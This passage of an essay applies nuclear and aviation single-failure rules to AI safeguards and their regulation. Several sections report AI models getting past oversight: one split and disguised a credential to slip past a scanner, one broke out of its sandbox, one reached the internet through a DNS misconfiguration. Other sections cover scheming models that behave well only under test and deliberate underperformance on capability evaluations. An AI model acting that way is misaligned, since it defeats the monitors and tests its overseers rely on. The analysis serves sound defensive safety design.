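- a filter, made by retraining a smaller copy of the same model, checks each answer before the user sees it;
- account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations and can suspend the account.

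The starting event is a user's dangerous request, disguised as a question about vaccine research. If the safeguards are independent, all three have to fail before the user gets the instructions. The only minimal cut set has order three, so the design appears to have one more safeguard than the single-failure rule requires.

But the filter and the model share an origin, so if the model doesn't recognize the disguised request as dangerous, the filter may not recognize the answer as dangerous either. The developer has not shown otherwise, so the draft rule counts the two as one component. That leaves two safeguards, and the design passes only if account monitoring is independent and can act in time.

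| What the analyst finds | What has to fail | Safeguards counted | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | Model, filter and monitoring | Three | Yes |
| Filter comes from the same model | The shared model, and monitoring | Two | Yes |
| Monitoring also reads only what the filter flags | The shared model | One | No |
| Monitoring reads everything, but only after the user has the answer | The shared model | One | No |

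The last two rows show why an analyst has to examine how monitoring works. To save money, the developer might send the monitoring system only the conversations that the filter flags. The system would then never see an answer that got past the filter. If the system reviews all conversations overnight, it may stop the customer from asking a second question, but the first answer has already gone out. Overnight review might still be enough if a weapon required dozens of answers over several weeks.

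Invented failure rates show how much the shared origin could matter. Suppose that the model answers one disguised request in 100, the filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, and monitoring misses one case in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance that a request succeeds is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that the filter misses half of the answers that the model should have refused to give. The chance rises to

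0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴,

which is 50 times higher. If monitoring also depends on the filter's flags, it adds nothing and the chance is 5 × 10⁻³, or 500 times the first figure. The filter could still miss only one answer in 100 when tested by itself, because an ordinary test would include many answers that the model would normally refuse to give.

The useful test is therefore to run the filter on cases that have already defeated the model. If testers collect 300 such cases and the filter catches every one, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of cases of that kind. The result applies only to the kinds of disguise the testers used. A developer could run this test in days, whereas reactor owners may wait decades to see enough pumps fail together. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, programs written by different people still failed on the same inputs,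 so buying a filter from another company would not remove the need for this test.

The number of safeguards that count also depends on the outcome. Suppose the danger is a model trying to take over outside computers during a training run. That attempt is the starting event, so the model's training to refuse cannot count as a safeguard. The filter cannot count either, because it may share whatever made the model misbehave. Account monitoring does not help because a training run has no customers to monitor. The developer therefore has no safeguards that count for this outcome and would need at least two, such as a sandbox and a separately managed network barrier.

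### Attackers choose what fails

Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can look for the moment when a failure would do the most harm, and can keep trying until every safeguard fails at once. Multiplying failure rates measured in ordinary use would then badly understate the risk. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, so aviation practice offers little help here. Ee and colleagues recommend that developers also study the methods of hostile actors, as cybersecurity specialists do.

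The attacker may also be the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes an internal model that worked on tasks for long periods. When a scanner blocked one of its attempts to use a login credential, the model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. On another task, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its work outside it. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles.

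Part of the draft rule holds up well against this objection. In a single-failure analysis, the analyst assumes that a safeguard fails, however unlikely that is, and looks for the one whose loss would be worst, which is also the one an attacker would choose. The rule is less convincing where it relies on a second safeguard to hold, because an attacker who has defeated the first has no reason to stop.

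How much the second safeguard adds depends on what the attacker can learn. Suppose that each of two safeguards lets through one attempt in 100, and that they fail independently. An attacker who sees only "request denied" has to defeat both at once, which takes about

100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts.

If the error messages reveal which safeguard blocked the request, the attacker can solve one problem, keep that part of the solution and work on the next. That takes only about

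100 + 100 = 200 attempts.

A developer could preserve more of the benefit by giving identical error messages and suspending accounts after repeated attempts. For AI, evidence that two safeguards are independent should therefore include tests by people or models who know about both and try to defeat them together. Passing such a test would not prove that a more capable attacker would fail.

### Misalignment is a design error

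A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In the FAA's terms, this is closer to an error than a failure, because every part of the computer may be working normally. A rule limited to failures would not cover the hazard that worries many AI researchers most.

The draft rule avoids this gap by counting errors as failures. The NRC's policy on digital protection systems sets a precedent by requiring applicants to assume a software fault that every train shares. An AI developer could similarly assume that all copies of a model have the same harmful aim and ask what would still stop them.

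Deciding which other models share the fault is harder. Developers often train models on similar data and with similar methods, so a monitor from another company may have the same weakness. Dung and Mai found that several alignment techniques could fail under the same condition. A cautious regulator might count only safeguards that do not depend on a frontier model, such as a disconnected network cable, a fixed limit on spending or an older, weaker model. An older model is less likely to share a frontier model's newly acquired aim, but it may be easier to fool.

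The NRC softened its requirement because it considered the shared software fault unlikely. No one has comparable grounds for calling misalignment unlikely, especially after the incidents of 2026. A regulator that applied the NRC's method to frontier AI would therefore have less reason to soften the requirement.

### A model may behave well only when tested

Some researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system hides its true abilities and goals. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) introduces work on safety cases for such models. A scheming model might refuse every dangerous request during tests and behave differently afterward. Its failure would be latent. More frequent testing helps catch latent failures in a backup pump, but it would not expose a scheming model because each test would give the same false result.

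A model does not have to scheme for tests to miss a problem. The researcher Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* that a fault can be too rare to appear in evaluations and still common enough to occur in use. Suppose that a model turns hostile in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing this:

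0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If the public then has a million conversations with the model each day, about 100 of them will go wrong. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when its long-running model showed unwanted behavior in internal use that had not appeared in earlier tests. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen and added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions.

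A reactor engineer assumes that undetectable failures have already happened, then adds a single failure. For AI, this means assuming that the model is already misaligned and that one other safeguard also fails. A developer would therefore need at least two independent safeguards besides the model's training.

The three-safeguard example would fail this stricter test even if account monitoring were perfect. The analyst would assume that the model and its related filter had already failed, then take monitoring as the single failure, which would leave no working safeguard. Good behavior in evaluations is still worth having, but the developer gets no credit for it under this test.

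OpenAI's practice partly fits this approach. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and cuts frontier training off from the live internet. Once models are in wider use, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The stricter test would not let alignment make up for weaker containment in this way.

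The extra safeguards would require a lot more computing. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A second monitor with a different origin could add as much again, and nobody has shown that it would catch a model that was deliberately hiding from it.

### Counting the model as one component

Whether a developer passes the draft rule depends on what counts as a component. All of a developer's safeguards may share a cloud provider, a security team and a chief executive who can order them switched off. If sharing any of these made the safeguards a single component, no developer could comply. But if a developer could count the model's refusals and its private reasoning as two safeguards because they involve different computations, almost any model would pass.

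Nuclear regulators had the same trouble with the word "system". They manage it through conventions about what an analyst has to consider and what is too improbable to include. An AI regulator could publish a similar list of shared causes. A reasonable first version, based largely on the failures of 2026, would include:

- the same model, or one derived from it;
- the same examples or instructions used for safety training;
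- the same server, network service or administrator account;
- the same person or team responding to alerts;
- the same contractor;
- the same unverified assumption, such as a belief that the test environment has no internet access.

The developer would have to show independence for every cause on the list, and could add others it found. Two filters on the same cloud service would have to survive an attack on that service, but not the loss of the whole company. The list would still involve judgment, and it would miss causes nobody has seen yet. But developers would at least be arguing about the same causes, and the regulator could extend the list after an incident.

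If the model is treated as one component, the draft rule would forbid releasing the weights of any model capable of a listed outcome. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without a filter or account monitoring, so one person's decision can remove every safeguard. Supporters of open models could fairly argue that the rule is too blunt, because it does not account for the benefits of open release or for defences elsewhere in society.

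The best reply is that the rule applies only to models that could bring about a listed outcome. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on inability, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A developer who made that case for a listed outcome would need no safeguards against it. The rule then depends on a test of ability, much as the airliner rule depends on the severity grade. A model that underperformed in the test, whether by accident or on purpose, would escape the rule. The regulator should therefore require a margin, for example by allowing for how much users could improve the model with better tools and further training. Buhl and colleagues include such a margin and call for a new safety case once a model exceeds it.

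### Systems that nobody can specify

An engineer knows what a valve is for and can list the ways it might stick, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model, whose developers may discover new abilities after training it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's September guidelines but worries about relying on lists of known risks, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

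A single-failure rule requires less than a full understanding of the model, because the analyst can assume that the model does the worst thing it can and then examine the safeguards meant to stop it. Examining them is feasible when they are conventional. Engineers can specify which connections a network barrier allows, inspect its settings and attack it to see if it holds. They can also check what happens when Control Room breaks down.

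It is much less feasible when the safeguard must interpret meaning. A filter for weapons instructions must recognize dangerous chemistry in a story, a translation or a computer program. No one can fully specify that task, and the filter is probably a learned model too. Applying the draft rule can still reveal that two filters have the same origin, but it cannot show that either one works.

The method therefore works better for some outcomes than for others. It suits preventing an agent from leaving its sandbox and preventing the theft of model weights, because the developer controls the boundary in both cases. For dangerous advice, it can support only the weaker claim that no known shared cause defeats both safeguards. It may not work at all for the gradual manipulation of public opinion, because no single answer constitutes the harm.

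Even the stronger cases assume that the analyst can bound what the model might do. On September 20, 2026, a research model got limited internet access through a mistake in OpenAI's configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Engineers understand DNS well, but the people who set up the barrier had not treated it as a way out. The Insider reports that a monitor, itself a model, detected the incident. Here a learned safeguard caught what a conventional one had missed, which is a reason to combine the two kinds rather than trust only the simpler one.

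Feakins and colleagues would add that a developer cannot leave the analysis until release. Engineers can use a different model for the filter at modest cost if they choose its origin early, but if they discover the shared origin a week before launch, they will be under pressure to argue that it does not matter.

### Who could enforce it

A developer could apply the rule to itself. OpenAI's September guidelines already contain much of what this would require, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After a team writes its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If no one acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

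The vetoes are a form of redundancy, because a dangerous run goes ahead only if every reviewer lets it. But the reviewers read the same safety case and work for the same company. If the case leaves out a shared cause of failure, they may all miss it. The dissenting report is the best protection against this, provided its author has time to examine the system and does not depend on the training team for information.

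Internal review also lets the company decide how strict to be. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" its risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. Outsiders could check a single-failure rule more easily than this standard, since they could ask whether the filter came from the same model as the product.

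Outside assessors have begun to get the access that such a check would require. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developer and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect this. This comes close to testing whether a model and its monitors are independent. But the assessors work under agreements with OpenAI, and their reports do not have the force of a license decision.

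The rule could also be an industry standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could define what counts as evidence of independence and keep the list of shared causes. It would have a conflict of interest if the companies it judged controlled its rules.

Under existing law, a regulator could impose the draft rule only indirectly. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties do not specify that safeguards must be independent. The Act mentions redundancy for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but only as one way to make them robust.

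The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, goes somewhat further. It calls for them to justify accepting the remaining risk and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work. If two safeguards share an untested weakness, the European Commission could object that the margin is too small, but a developer could dispute that interpretation of the code.

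California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. New York's RAISE Act also centers on published safety plans and incident reports.

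The California law does offer one route to enforcement. A large developer has to follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not. If a company voluntarily wrote a single-failure rule into its framework, it would be legally required to follow that rule. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such commitments vague.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the California and EU laws, covers models it has released and only some risks from models it uses internally. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

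Laws that require audits would help enforce the draft rule, but an independent auditor is not an independent safeguard. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its plan even if the plan relies on one model to check itself. The law or standard would have to require auditors to look for shared causes of failure.

OpenAI has asked for stronger rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. In December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what governments would do. A licensing agency could require developers to meet the draft rule before a model passes a threshold,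 as the FAA does with its single-failure ban before certifying an airliner. The agency would need engineers who could examine the developer's systems and find any shared cause of failure that the application had left out.

Such an agency would also need reports of partial failures. AI developers could report every case in which one cause defeats two safeguards, as reactor owners do for trains, even if a third safeguard holds. Thezvi similarly wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something prevents it. Over time, these reports would show how often two safeguards fail in the same case.
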